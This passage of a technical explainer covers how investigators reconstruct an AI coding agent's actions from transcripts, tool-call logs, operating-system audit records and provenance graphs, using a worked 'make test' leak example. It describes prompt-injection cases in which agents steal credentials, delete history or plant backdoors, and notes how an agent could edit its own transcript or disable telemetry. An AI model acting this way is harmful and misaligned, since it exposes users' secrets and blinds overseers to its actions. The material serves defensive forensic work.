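# Reconstructing what an AI agent did: tool-call logs and system-level provenance

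## What records does an AI agent leave when it acts?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model selects actions and other software carries them out. Programmers use agents to write and test code, and some people keep one permanently connected to their email and calendar. Because an agent works on real machines with real permissions, it can delete files, expose passwords, or break into a system that nobody asked it to touch. Finding out what it did is a task for digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers, and depends on whatever records the agent and the machines around it kept.

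The software that runs an agent can record the conversation, the actions the model requested and the results. The operating system can also record the events that followed on the machine. Investigators can use those events to build a provenance graph, a map of the programs, files and network connections that could have influenced one another. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) distinguishes knowing what an agent has permission to do from being able to prove what it did, and cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own test agents four days later.

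### From a request to a running program

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a language model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that passes prompts and results between them. The framework and control loop usually come as one piece of software, the harness. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines the harness as the scaffold that manages an agent's context, tools, prompts, state and control flow. Claude Code, for example, is a harness that the AI company Anthropic built around its Claude models.

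A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it emits a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool, such as "run a shell command", and supplies the arguments, such as the command itself. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a cycle in which the harness sends the model the user's prompt, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, tool calls or both. The harness runs each call and sends back the output, and the model replies again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

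In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in one file. Claude asks to run "npm test" and gets back three failures. It asks to read two files, then requests an edit and a second test run, and reports in plain text that the tests pass. Over these four rounds, Claude only requested the reads, edit and test runs, and the harness carried them out.

An operator can also add hooks to the harness. These are small pieces of code that can intercept, change or block a tool call before it runs. When a rule forbids a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. A tool call is therefore evidence of a request, and the returned result helps show whether anything ran.

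Tools also differ in how much a single call can trigger. A call to a file-reading tool only reads a file, which its arguments identify. A call to a shell tool can do almost anything. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the user could, including build tools, system utilities and scripts. What happens after such a command starts depends on the operating system and the programs on the machine.

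### What the operating system does with a command

A process is a running program, together with its memory and open files. Linux gives each process a number. A process starts another by duplicating itself, as described in the Linux manual page *fork(2)*. The original is the parent process and the copy is the child process. The child gets its own number and inherits access to the files that the parent had open, and Linux records its parent's number. The child then commonly loads a different program. Because a child can start further processes, a harness that runs one shell command can end up with many descendant processes.

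The kernel is the core of the operating system and, according to CNCF's *eBPF*, the only part with unlimited access to the hardware. All other programs, including the harness, run outside the kernel and request its services through system calls, which the manual page *syscalls(2)* describes as the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel. A process needs a system call to open a file, start a program or connect to a network address, and it can do very little to the rest of the machine without one. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a single instruction to find and fix a bug in a login module, which can lead to a long run of system calls as the agent reads files, starts a compiler and launches tests.

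Operators often run agents in a container, which packages a program with everything it depends on and isolates it from other software. Containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, according to TechTarget's *containers (container-based virtualization or containerization)*, so a recorder in that kernel can pick up system calls from both inside and outside the container.

An audit log is a file in which the operating system records security-relevant events. On Linux, according to Red Hat's *Auditing the system*, the kernel filters system calls against rules set by an administrator, and a background program writes the matching ones to the log. Red Hat gives an example in which a user tries to display a protected configuration file with the program "cat". The entry records the time, the system call ("open") and its failure, the numbers of the cat process and its parent, the user's number,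 the file's path and the full command line, but not why the user wanted the file. It also records a login number, which every later process inherits even when the user switches to another account.

eBPF is a Linux facility that runs small programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a system call. The kernel first checks that the program will run to completion and will not crash the system, and normally, the *eBPF Documentation* adds, only a privileged process may load one. AgentSight and other recent tools for monitoring agents use eBPF because it requires no change to the agent's code.

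### One command, "make test"

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to check whether a recent change has broken anything. The agent calls its shell tool with the command "make test". The program Make reads a build script, a file of instructions kept alongside the code, and runs the steps listed under "test". One step starts a Python program that reads a file containing a secret key and writes a report to the disk. Both the Python program and Make exit without an error, and the harness returns a success message to the model.

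Later, an upload service, which was running before the agent started, finds the new report and sends it to an outside address.

The tool-call log holds one line for all of this: "make test", succeeded.

The harness is an ancestor of the shell, make and the Python program, but not of the upload service. Only the report on the disk connects the agent's command to the outgoing data. The motive is also unclear, since the build step might be part of a clumsy but legitimate diagnostic, or an attacker might have secretly added it to the project months ago.

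In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) staged a clearly hostile case with the same structure. An agent wrote a script and added it to the machine's schedule of recurring jobs. Later the system's scheduler, which the agent had not started, ran the script and opened a connection for an attacker. By then the agent's process could have ended hours earlier, and only the files it had written linked its actions to the connection.

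### Four kinds of record

Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, catalogue the traces an AI system leaves over its life, from the purchase of training data to the bills for its use. For a single run like this one, an investigator would mostly look for a transcript, a tool-call log, operating-system events and the logs of outside services.

The harness writes a transcript, the full record of one agent run: prompts, model output, tool calls and results. Claude Code saves it as a plain-text file in the user's home directory and deletes it after 30 days by default, and users can turn transcripts off entirely. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied the equivalent files in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They ran it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see what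 had changed. They judged the transcripts the richest single source. In the running example, the transcript would hold the developer's request, the model's remarks and the text that "make test" printed.

An agent has considerable influence over its transcript. Much of the text is the model's own output, including any account of its reasons, and that account may be incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert found that the model's provider determines how much of the reasoning reaches the file, and that some providers return only a summary, with the rest encrypted. The agent may also be able to alter the file afterwards. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's transcripts are unencrypted and that the operating system's file permissions are "the only protection". An agent that can run any command its user could run also has the user's file permissions, unless the operator restricts it further.

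The tool-call log records only the agent's tool calls and their results, not the conversation. The harness or the agent's provider writes it, often as part of the transcript. In OpenClaw's files, each call has a tool name, arguments and an identifier, and a later entry repeats the identifier with the output, an error flag and the time. Entries for shell commands may also include a duration and an exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded or failed. OpenClaw also writes the start and end of each tool run to a separate runtime log, which it deletes after 24 hours. Gruber and Hilgert interpret a call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript as a sign that somebody has tampered with the transcript.

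The agent writes each call in the log, and the command it runs produces the result. A script that prints "all tests passed" puts those words in the log regardless of what else it did. A log on the agent's own machine can later be edited in the same ways as the transcript, but an ordinary file command can't reach a copy on the provider's servers.

The kernel and the recording program attached to it write the operating-system events, and the harness plays no part. An agent without administrator rights influences this record mainly through the actions it takes, which the kernel records. An agent with administrator rights can also switch Linux auditing off with one command, although this may leave an entry because the audit system can log changes to its own configuration. What the log contains depends at least as much on the administrator's rules. In the running example, it would contain the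 reading of the key file only if someone had already set a rule that covered that file or that kind of system call.

Outside services that the agent or its descendants contacted, such as the model host, a code repository or a mail server, keep their own logs. Staeves and colleagues note that model hosts may log requests and responses and typically retain usage and billing records, and that these logs and records may be the only evidence when investigators cannot access the model itself. The agent determines which requests reach a service, but it would have to break into the service to change the log. The difficulty for investigators is that the log belongs to someone else. The machine at the outside address probably recorded the report's arrival, but its owner may be unwilling to hand over that record.

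An outside log also identifies an account but rarely the agent using it. Goli observes that agents often work through shared service accounts or borrowed user credentials, which makes attribution difficult. The same problem can arise on the developer's own machine if the agent runs under the developer's login, because the audit log then records the same user ID for both the developer's actions and the agent's.

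### Three questions and the semantic gap

An investigator with some of these records in hand has to establish what happened, what caused it and who answers for it.

*What happened* refers to events. In the example, it covers which program read the key, whether the key ended up in the report, and where the report went.

*What caused it* has two parts that are easy to confuse. The first is the mechanical sequence, in which `make` started the Python program, which wrote the file that the upload service sent. The second is why the agent issued the command. Gruber and Hilgert propose sorting each action by its origin: the user instructed it directly, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it alone, or the evidence is insufficient to tell. Running the agent again is a weak test of the cause, because the same request can lead to different actions. When Gruber and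 Hilgert repeated a request for a reminder under fixed conditions, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks, which left different traces.

*Who answers for the action* depends on what caused it. Staeves and colleagues argue that investigators can attribute an AI system's malicious action to a person only if they can link the action to what prompted it. In the example, the candidates include the developer, whoever wrote the build step, the operator of the upload service and the company behind the agent. A complete list of events would not be enough to determine which of them is responsible.

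An agent's purpose and its effects mostly appear in different records. Zheng and colleagues call this separation the semantic gap, meaning the distance between an agent's high-level intent, as expressed in its prompts and replies, and its low-level actions on the system. In the example, the transcript includes a purpose (run the tests) and an outcome (success) but does not mention the key file. The operating system's events, if the rules were broad enough, show a Python process opening the key file and a service connecting to an outside address, with no reference to a test, a developer or an agent.

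Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that is supposed to tidy up some code. While looking up documentation, it takes in a malicious instruction from a web page and plants a backdoor. A monitor on the agent's side would accurately record that a script ran successfully, and one on the system's side would accurately record that a shell wrote to a file.

In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) make a slightly different distinction, between what the agent's software *reported* and what was *observed* on the machine. Neither can be reliably inferred from the other. A shell command in a transcript does not prove that the corresponding process ran, and a process's connection to a network address does not reveal which agent's action, if any, caused it. Wong and Chen also warn against guessing which records belong together. If two agents run their tests at the same moment on one machine, matching the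 records by time alone can assign the key file to the wrong agent, and they consider a false attribution potentially more damaging than an admitted unknown.

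## What can a log of tool calls prove, and what does it miss?

Operators can collect tool-call logs across a whole company with little effort. The software company Elastic did so in May 2026, after it had given hundreds of developers a coding agent called Cursor and realised that it had no record of what the agent did on their laptops. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a script of about 280 lines that Cursor runs as a hook at set points in its work, such as before and after a shell command, before a file read and after an edit. In two months the script logged more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines. (Elastic sells the software that stores and searches them.)

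### What an entry contains

Elastic's sample entry comes from "npm test", a command that runs a project's tests. It records the time, the developer's user name and email address, the machine, the agent, the model, the session, the tool and the full command. The status and duration fields are empty because this hook fires before the command starts. Elastic designed the script to leave out prompts, model replies and file contents so that it could assure its engineers that nobody was reading their code or conversations.

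Claude Code can export similar events without a custom script if an operator enables the export first. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code sends one event for each permission decision and another for each tool call that finishes, and both carry the same call identifier.

A third version comes from OpenTelemetry, an open project that publishes common formats for monitoring data. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, and related spans form a trace. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for running a tool. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for the agent itself, which record its name, version, model and conversation. Both documents are still in development, so the fields may change.

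| | Elastic's Cursor hook | Anthropic's Claude Code events | OpenTelemetry's tool span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command or arguments | Yes | Only with detailed logging on | Opt-in |
| Output | No file contents | Size only | Opt-in, and only if the call succeeded |
| Outcome | Status, once the action ends | Success or failure, duration, error type | Error type, if the call failed |
| Approval | No separate field | Decision and its source | No field |
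| Person | User name and email | Account email, if signed in | No field |
| User's prompt | No | Length only, unless enabled | No field |

OpenTelemetry advises tools not to record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because the content is often large and sensitive. If Claude Code ran "make test" with default settings, an investigator would learn from its events that a shell tool ran for some seconds and succeeded, but not which command it ran.

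### What no other record supplies

An agent often shares the developer's login, so security software on the laptop can't distinguish commands a person typed from those a model generated. Elastic built its log partly to make that distinction possible after an incident.

The log can also tie actions to a request. Claude Code gives every user prompt an identifier and attaches it to each event until the next prompt, so an investigator can pull out all the calls made after one prompt and sort them by time. But a call can come after a prompt without being caused by it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) opens with a scenario in which a developer asks OpenClaw to summarise recent issues, the bug reports and requests attached to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. One issue contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to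 an outside address and deletes the project's history, and the logs show only a series of apparently legitimate tool calls.

This underestimates a full transcript, which would contain the text of the malicious issue, returned by an earlier call. It is about right for a log like Elastic's, which records the commands but not the content.

System events also don't record approvals. Claude Code's decision events distinguish a one-time "yes" from a standing permission, and a "no" from a prompt that the user dismissed. They also identify decisions that a hook made. A last category, "config", covers everything the software decided without asking: a company policy, a rule in the user's settings, a permission from earlier in the session, or a tool it treats as safe. The event doesn't indicate which of these applied. For Cowork, an agent in its desktop app, Anthropic also documents a field for an automatic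 classifier's verdict. An "accept" in the log is therefore weak evidence that a person approved anything, unless its source is a user's choice. The permission step can also rewrite a command while approving it, and the decision and result events then contain different commands.

Claude Code's exported events exclude the model's stated reasons, so those reasons are found only in the transcript, if they appear at all. A stated reason shows what the model wrote before it acted, and an investigator can test it against the rest of the transcript, but it doesn't establish why the model acted. Gruber and Hilgert cite evaluations, some by model providers, in which reasoning models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers.

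### What investigators recovered from OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert's study of OpenClaw is the most detailed account so far of what an investigator can recover from an agent's own files. Besides transcripts, they found the agent's settings and older backups, login credentials, daily memory notes, files users had sent it, the definitions and run histories of scheduled jobs, and a list of tasks it had delegated to other agents.

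When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw keeps the transcript and only renames it and removes it from an index. The transcripts also preserve earlier versions of other files. If the agent edited its memory notes with a file tool, the call contains the text it wrote, so an investigator can rebuild the notes as they stood at the time. The transcripts don't record edits that the user made by hand.

The study also found that, with some model providers, OpenClaw forwards only the final answer to the user's chat app, without the reasoning or tool calls. A user may not have known that a command ran, even though the transcript on the same machine contains it.

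An investigator traces a tool call back through the transcript to whatever prompted it, which might be a user's message, a memory note, a scheduled job or the model's own earlier reasoning. The investigator then grades the action, from directly instructed to autonomous or indeterminate. Job histories help find actions with no user message just before them, although the user may have asked for the job weeks earlier.

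Delegation makes the grading harder. OpenClaw can start a subagent, a temporary second agent that handles part of a task and has its own transcript. That transcript labels the main agent's instructions "user", so someone who read only this file would conclude that a person had directly instructed the action. The reader can correct this mistake by checking the main agent's transcript, which contains the call that started the subagent, or the session index, which may name the subagent's parent.

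Gruber and Hilgert describe the grading as interpretation, and they report no test of whether two investigators would reach the same grade. They studied one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, examined only the disk, not memory or network traffic, and did not check how long the traces last. More fundamentally, OpenClaw does not save the exact text the model received before each decision. An investigator can only approximate it from notes, settings and messages, some of which may have changed since. Because the model's choices vary between runs, even a complete copy of that text wouldn't be enough to identify one explanation.

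### Where the log falls short

A log can contain a command that never ran. Elastic's entry for "npm test" exists before the test starts, so it would look the same if the laptop had crashed at that moment. An entry written after a command finishes is better evidence that it ran, but a missing entry is weak evidence that it didn't. For example, a script might upload a file and then fail. OpenTelemetry defines the result field only for successful calls, so the span would show an error type and no output, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that nothing had happened. A recorded result can also be false if someone has edited the file that holds it.

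One command can do many things that a tool-call log doesn't record. Suppose an agent writes a 200-line script with its file-writing tool and then runs it. With detailed logging on, Claude Code's result event cuts any argument after 512 characters, so it would contain only the start of the script. The transcript would contain the whole script, for as long as the transcript is kept. Neither would list the files the script opened or the processes it started.

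The same problem affects searches. To find agents that touched credentials, Elastic searches the file-path field of its log for names such as those ending in ".pem", a common format for keys. This finds a key the agent opened with its file-reading tool, but it would miss the key in the "make test" example, because a Python program opened that key and the log holds only the command that led to it.

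How well a log shows what an agent touched depends on which tools the agent uses. On Elastic's machines, file reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, so the log may be fairly exact for most calls. It describes the effects of shell commands worst.

Programs without hooks or tracing do not appear in the log. In the "make test" example, the missing program is the upload service, which was not part of the agent. The agent itself can also be missing. Elastic pushes its hooks to some machines through the company's Cursor account, so if a developer logs in there with a personal account, the agent's actions are not logged. Ordinary mistakes also kept events out of the log. Cursor reads its hook settings only at startup, so for a while Elastic's deployment tools reported success on every machine while no events arrived. Cursor also splits a hook's path at spaces, so a script in a folder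 with a space in its name never ran and produced no error.

Some agents keep no usable record of their tool calls. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents, and found that the study had recovered no structured record of tool calls. AutoGen's developers had by then deprecated its runtime logging.

Trace identifiers make it possible to follow a command into some of the programs it starts. When tracing is on, Claude Code puts the identifier of the current tool call into an environment variable, a named value that child processes inherit. Any descendant written to read the variable can attach its spans to the same trace. Claude Code also sends the identifier with its requests to Anthropic's models and to some outside tool servers. Both methods need a direct connection, either from parent to child or from sender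 to receiver.

A file on a disk provides neither. When the Python program in the example writes its report, the file does not include the identifier. The upload service was already running, so it inherited nothing from the agent, and it reads the report as it would any other file. The trace ends at "make test" or, at best, at the Python program. Even if the agent's operator added tracing to the upload service, its spans would form a separate trace.

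The developer or the agent may also be able to change the log. On macOS, the developer's account can write to Elastic's log file until a separate program sends the entries to a server, and the coding agent normally runs under that same account. A developer with administrator rights can also remove the hooks. Elastic acknowledges both problems and relies on a cruder check, looking for laptops that stay active but stop sending events. That would reveal a missing log but not a change to one line.

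Faster export leaves less time to tamper with the log. Claude Code sends its events every five seconds by default, and an administrator can lock the destination so that a developer's settings can't change it. The administrator must separately lock the setting that turns export on. Otherwise, a developer can turn export off, and an agent that can edit the developer's settings may be able to turn it off for later sessions.

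### Events that disappear

A log can be accurate and well protected but still incomplete. Elastic designed its script to fail open because it didn't want to block its engineers' work. If the hook crashes, Cursor carries on with the action and the log has no entry for it. Other entries are recorded but later expire. OpenClaw keeps entries in its register of subagent runs for an hour by default and its runtime logs for 24 hours, while Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days.

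The best-documented loss of logs happened at a provider, OpenAI (2026), which described missing audit logs on its API Platform, which companies use to build on its models. These logs record administrative actions, such as creating a key or adding a user, rather than agents' tool calls. But a tool-call log that passes through a similar chain of services could fail in the same way.

In November 2025, OpenAI split one service into several smaller ones. One of the new services lacked a setting needed to publish audit events, so it dropped every event from the functions that had moved to it. An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring that should have caught this, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events. Customers noticed the missing events before OpenAI did, and OpenAI opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after about three months of losses. It deployed a fix in a little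 over two hours.

Recovering the data was harder. The fault affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of keys, users and projects. OpenAI rebuilt what it could from its databases, but for six types it could restore only the latest change to each item. The field that identified who had acted, including the user, key and network address, was stored nowhere else and cannot be recovered. For those months, a customer might see that someone had created a key but be unable to find out from OpenAI who did it. OpenAI suggested that customers check their own identity and change records.

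OpenAI now watches for drops in the number of logged events of each type, and is adding a second copy of the person's or key's identity to the database records. The episode suggests that an investigator should check that a log was working during the period in question before treating a missing entry as evidence that something didn't happen.

### Can better agent-level records close the gaps?

One reply is that today's logs are poor because their designers built them for debugging and billing, and that a harness could record much more. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 71 works and propose a common structure for such records, which represents a run as a graph. The nodes include items, such as a prompt, a retrieved document, a memory note or a tool's output, and steps, such as a tool call or a piece of reasoning. Nine types of labelled links connect the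 nodes.

The labels show whether an item *supports* a decision, meaning that it justifies it, or only *influenced* it, a distinction that a plain log doesn't record. Wang and colleagues give the example of a false memory note that causes an action without supporting it. In the scenario from Chen and colleagues, such a graph could link the malicious issue to the reading of the credentials and label the link as influence. The harness would still have to detect the link, which is difficult when a model has read many documents before acting.

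Wang and colleagues also ask how each record was produced and what protects it from later changes. Few of the works they surveyed reported traces that were tamper-evident (any alteration would be detectable) or attested (certified by a trusted component). No benchmark in their catalogue tested the complete chain from evidence to action. They built the catalogue by following citations from fifteen starting works, so it may omit relevant systems, and no second person independently checked their coding of the works.

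*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a runtime, the software layer that carries out an agent's actions. Its main purpose is to stop agents that acquire new tools from also gaining new permissions or leaking data, but a separate part records what the agent attempted and what happened. Its method of recording calls to outside services is designed for cases where a program crashes after the service has completed an action but before the answer comes back. An ordinary log would show a failed call, and the agent might repeat an action that had already succeeded.

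Agent libOS therefore stores the intended action and its permission in a database, then checks the permission again before contacting the outside service. Afterwards it classifies the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. If a crash leaves the outcome in doubt, the entry stays "unknown" unless the service can supply a receipt, and the runtime does not repeat the action automatically. Typed links connect the model's output, the tool call, the permission, any human approval and the effect. A completeness check shows whether any link the operation requires is missing.

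Agent libOS directly addresses some of these gaps. It records requests separately from confirmed effects and reveals when a record is missing, which an ordinary log does not. Such a check might have exposed OpenAI's dropped events in November. Agent libOS also records which stored items went into the model's input and which were left out or shortened, so an investigator would have to guess less than Gruber and Hilgert did with OpenClaw.

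The log can also include operations inside some scripts. When an agent writes a new tool for itself, the tool's code runs in a restricted environment and can act on the machine only by calling the runtime, which can then record each operation. In Zhang's tests of the full runtime, all 33 tasks succeeded and the rate of unauthorised effects was 0 out of 119. Those results concern permissions and provide little evidence of how well an investigator could reconstruct a run.

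The remaining gaps come from the recorder's position in the runtime. Zhang does not claim to confine programs as a kernel could, and the design does not cover actions that bypass the runtime. Some tool servers run as ordinary programs under the host's account and can open files and connections without going through it. An administrator with access to the database can alter the evidence. Zhang also notes that a complete set of links does not prove that the service at the other end behaved honestly.

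With better agent-level records, an investigator could establish much more firmly what the agent requested, who or what allowed it, and what information the runtime received about the outcome. But those records would still come from the system under investigation and cover only what passed through it. In the running example, a record of "make test" could pass every completeness check and still contain nothing about the key file or the upload.

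## How does a provenance graph reconstruct what happened?

The operating system can record the reading of the key file and the upload, but it also records everything else on the machine. In 2003, King and Chen at the University of Michigan exposed a computer to the internet as bait for intruders and logged what happened inside it. One day's log held about 1.2 million events, not counting repeats between the same two objects, and included a break-in, a separate attack, start-up scripts and one researcher's own logins. In *Backtracking Intrusions*, they used this log to test BackTracker, a program that takes one suspicious file or process and finds the earlier events that could have led to it. The search reduced the log to 9,825 events, and a few filters reduced those to 28.

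BackTracker and its successors can do this because they treat the log as a graph and search backwards through it.

### Nodes, edges and the direction of influence

*ProGQL* (Shao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines a provenance graph as G = (V, E). Each node in V is a process, a file or a network connection. Each edge e(u, v) in E is a recorded event through which node u could have influenced node v. An edge has a start time ts(e), an end time te(e) and often other details, such as the amount of data.

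An edge points in the direction that data flows. When a process reads a file, the edge runs from the file to the process, even though the process performs the read.

| Event | Influence runs from | to |
|---|---|---|
| Read | file | process |
| Write | process | file |
| Fork (start a child process) | parent process | child process |
| Exec (load a different program) | program file | process |
| Send | process | network connection |
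| Receive | network connection | process |

Each node needs a stable identity. Linux reuses process numbers, so BackTracker adds a version number to each one. It identifies a file by its location in the storage system rather than by its name, so it can still follow the file after someone renames it.

Two events form a chain if the first leads into the node where the second starts, and the first starts before the second ends. In Shao and colleagues' notation, e₂(u₂, v₂) could depend on e₁(u₁, v₁) if v₁ = u₂ and ts(e₁) < te(e₂). For example, a file read that ends at 10:00 can't have been influenced by a write to the file that starts at 10:05.

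An edge records only a possible influence. King and Chen distinguish affecting an object from controlling it. An intruder who changes a program file gains a lot of control over whatever runs it later, but one who creates a file in a shared folder gains very little control over programs that list the folder, even though they technically depend on the new file. BackTracker mostly ignores such weak influences, because otherwise a process that listed the folder would depend on every process that had ever created, renamed or deleted a file there.

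### From BackTracker to CamFlow

BackTracker ran the monitored computer as a virtual machine and recorded events from outside it. Later systems moved the recorder into the operating system. Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues (2006), in *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems*, built PASS, a storage system that automatically kept the ancestry of every item. The prototype was for scientists, according to Holland, Seltzer and colleagues (2007) in *PASSing the provenance challenge*, and initially had nothing to do with intruders.

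In 2012, *Hi-Fi*, by Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, returned to forensics and collected provenance through Linux Security Modules, the points where the kernel checks whether to allow an operation. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of the field by Inam, Chen and colleagues, gives two reasons for using these checkpoints. Other researchers had already examined them closely to verify that no security-relevant operation could bypass them. They are also active early in start-up, so a recorder there can trace every process back to the machine's first one. But they come after the ordinary permission checks, so the recorder may miss failed attempts.

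Bates, Butler and Moyer (2014) observed in *Linux Provenance Modules* that mainstream operating systems had still not adopted automatic provenance collection, partly because researchers kept building it at different layers and could not agree on one. Their framework generalised Hi-Fi's approach and added protection against tampering. Pasquier, Han and colleagues presented CamFlow in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017). It follows the same approach, and Inam and colleagues consider it faster and easier to maintain.

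Hi-Fi, Linux Provenance Modules and CamFlow all need a specially built or modified kernel, according to a comparison in *TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021). Companies are reluctant to modify the kernels of machines they depend on, which helps explain why newer recorders use eBPF.

### Backward tracking

Backward tracking answers the question "what could have caused this?" BackTracker's version needs only the log and a starting point:

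1. Put the suspicious object in the graph and give it a time threshold, which is the earliest time at which the investigator knows that something was wrong with it.
2. Read the log in reverse, from the last event to the first.
3. For each event, check whether the node it leads into is already in the graph, and whether the event happened before that node's threshold. If either answer is no, skip the event.
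4. Otherwise, add the event. If its source is not yet in the graph, add the source too, with the time of this event as its threshold.

The source gets this threshold because anything that reached it later could not have been passed on through that event. The search needs only one pass through the log because it runs backwards in time. Each object therefore enters the graph at the latest time it could have mattered, and its threshold never has to be raised.

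Some events last for a while. For example, two processes may share memory for an hour. BackTracker does not record each access, so it treats the whole hour as one event. If an event lasts from x to y and the node it leads into has threshold t, BackTracker adds the event if x < t. If the source node is new to the graph, it gets the threshold min(t, y).

Taking the minimum prevents the search from treating later events as causes of earlier ones. Suppose process A shares memory with process B from time 1 to time 100. B writes a file at time 10, and A reads a message at time 50. A search that applied Shao and colleagues' condition only to neighbouring pairs of events would accept both links, because A read the message before the sharing ended and the sharing started before B wrote the file. The message would then appear to have influenced a file written 40 time units before A read it. BackTracker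 gives A a threshold of 10, so it rejects the message.

### "make test", event by event

The table below is an invented but realistic log of the running example, in which an agent ran "make test" and an upload service later sent the resulting report to an outside address. Process numbers are in brackets. The table combines each fork with the exec that follows it and leaves out the many libraries and settings files the programs would also read.

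It also includes two events unrelated to the leak. The upload service read an invoice before the agent started, and a developer edited the report after the upload.

| No. | Time | Recorded event | Influence | Backward search from event 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:00 | Upload service (880) reads the invoice | invoice → 880 | Kept, although unrelated |
| 2 | 14:10:00 | Harness (4100) receives data from the model host | model host → 4100 | Kept |
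| 3 | 14:10:01 | Harness (4100) starts a shell (4212) | 4100 → 4212 | Kept |
| 4 | 14:10:02 | Shell (4212) starts Make (4213) | 4212 → 4213 | Kept |
| 5 | 14:10:03 | Make (4213) reads the build script | build script → 4213 | Kept |
| 6 | 14:10:04 | Make (4213) starts Python (4220) | 4213 → 4220 | Kept |
| 7 | 14:10:05 | Python (4220) reads the key file | key file → 4220 | Kept |
| 8 | 14:10:06 | Python (4220) writes the report | 4220 → report | Kept |
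| 9 | 14:25:00 | Upload service (880) reads the report | report → 880 | Kept |
| 10 | 14:25:01 | Upload service (880) sends data to an outside address | 880 → outside address | Starting point |
| 11 | 14:40:00 | Text editor (4305) writes the report | 4305 → report | Rejected: too late |

The investigator starts from the suspicious upload, event 10. The search skips event 11 because it came later, and adds the upload service to the graph with a threshold of 14:25:01. Event 9 leads into the service one second earlier, so the search adds the report with a threshold of 14:25:00. Event 8 adds the Python program, and event 7 adds the key file. The search continues through Make and the build script to the shell, the harness and the connection to the model host.

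The text editor wrote to a file that the upload service read, so a graph without times would link it to the upload. It is excluded only because the edit happened at 14:40, after the report's threshold of 14:25:00.

The invoice passes the same test because the upload service read it at 14:02, before the service's threshold of 14:25:01. The search therefore keeps event 1, and the invoice becomes a possible source of the leaked data, although the service had read it for a different upload. Nothing in the log distinguishes that read from the read of the report, except that it happened 23 minutes earlier.

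Some newer systems build the times into the graph itself. *vCause* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a versioned graph, which gets a new node each time an object changes. The report as Python left it and the report as the editor left it are then two different nodes, and only Python's version has a path to the upload. This simplifies the backward search, because the possible causes of a node are just the nodes with a path to it. The invoice still has a path to the upload, so it remains a possible cause.

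### What the graph adds to one line of the tool-call log

The tool-call log for the same period holds one line: "make test", succeeded. The graph holds this chain:

harness → shell → Make → Python → report → upload service → outside address

In the graph, the build script leads into Make, and the key file leads into Python. An investigator can now see which program read the key, which file it wrote afterwards, and which process read that file and contacted the outside address. The report connects the agent's command to the upload service, which trace identifiers can't do.

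The graph doesn't prove that the key left the machine. Python read the key file one second before writing the report, but the report might contain only the words "12 tests passed". Audit logs usually can't show whether the key was in it. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich) lists 80 system calls that a thorough recorder should log. It logs every argument except the data itself, so the log shows that a process wrote to a file but not what it wrote. The amount of data written helps a little, because a report smaller than the key is unlikely to contain all of it. Opening the report now wouldn't show what was sent, because the developer changed the file after the service read it, at 14:40. Methods that follow individual bytes could answer the question, but with much higher overhead.

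The search also ends at the build script. If an attacker added the harmful step months ago, the event that would identify the attacker is in a log from that time, which may no longer exist.

And the graph doesn't close the semantic gap. Somebody still has to match process 4212 to a tool call in the agent's own records.

### Forward tracking

Forward tracking works in the opposite direction, finding what a given starting point could have affected. It reads the same log from the beginning and adds an event to the graph if the event's source is already there and the event happened after the source was affected.

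In 2005, King, Mao and colleagues added forward search to BackTracker in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*. They describe an attacker who replaces the standard program for listing files with one that also sends users' private files to a collection site. Once somebody notices the altered program, a forward search can identify whose files it leaked, so those users can cancel their credit cards.

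In the running example, a forward search from the key file at 14:10:05 leads to Python, the report, the upload service and the outside address. A forward search from the shell at 14:10:01 finds the same chain with Make at the front, and these are the things the agent's command could have affected. Neither search finds the invoice, because nothing the agent did could have influenced it. But forward searches produce false links too. If the upload service had sent the invoice to an accountant at 14:30, after reading the report, the search from the key file would list the accountant's server as another place where the key might have gone.

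An investigator can keep only the events that appear in both a forward search from the agent's shell and a backward search from the upload. This removes the invoice, but it also removes the key file and the build script, which influenced the chain without being among the agent's effects. The remaining events are good evidence of a route from the agent to the upload, but they no longer show what data may have been sent.

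King and colleagues also extended the search across several machines. If machine A sends a packet to machine B, an investigator can join their logs by matching the packet's addresses and sequence number. They tested this by releasing a modified computer worm on four web servers that were also handling ordinary traffic. Starting from an alarm on one server, they traced the worm back to the server where it had entered, then searched forward from there to examine the other servers it had contacted. The method only works on machines whose logs the investigator can get, so in the running example the trail stops at the outside address.

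### Dependency explosion

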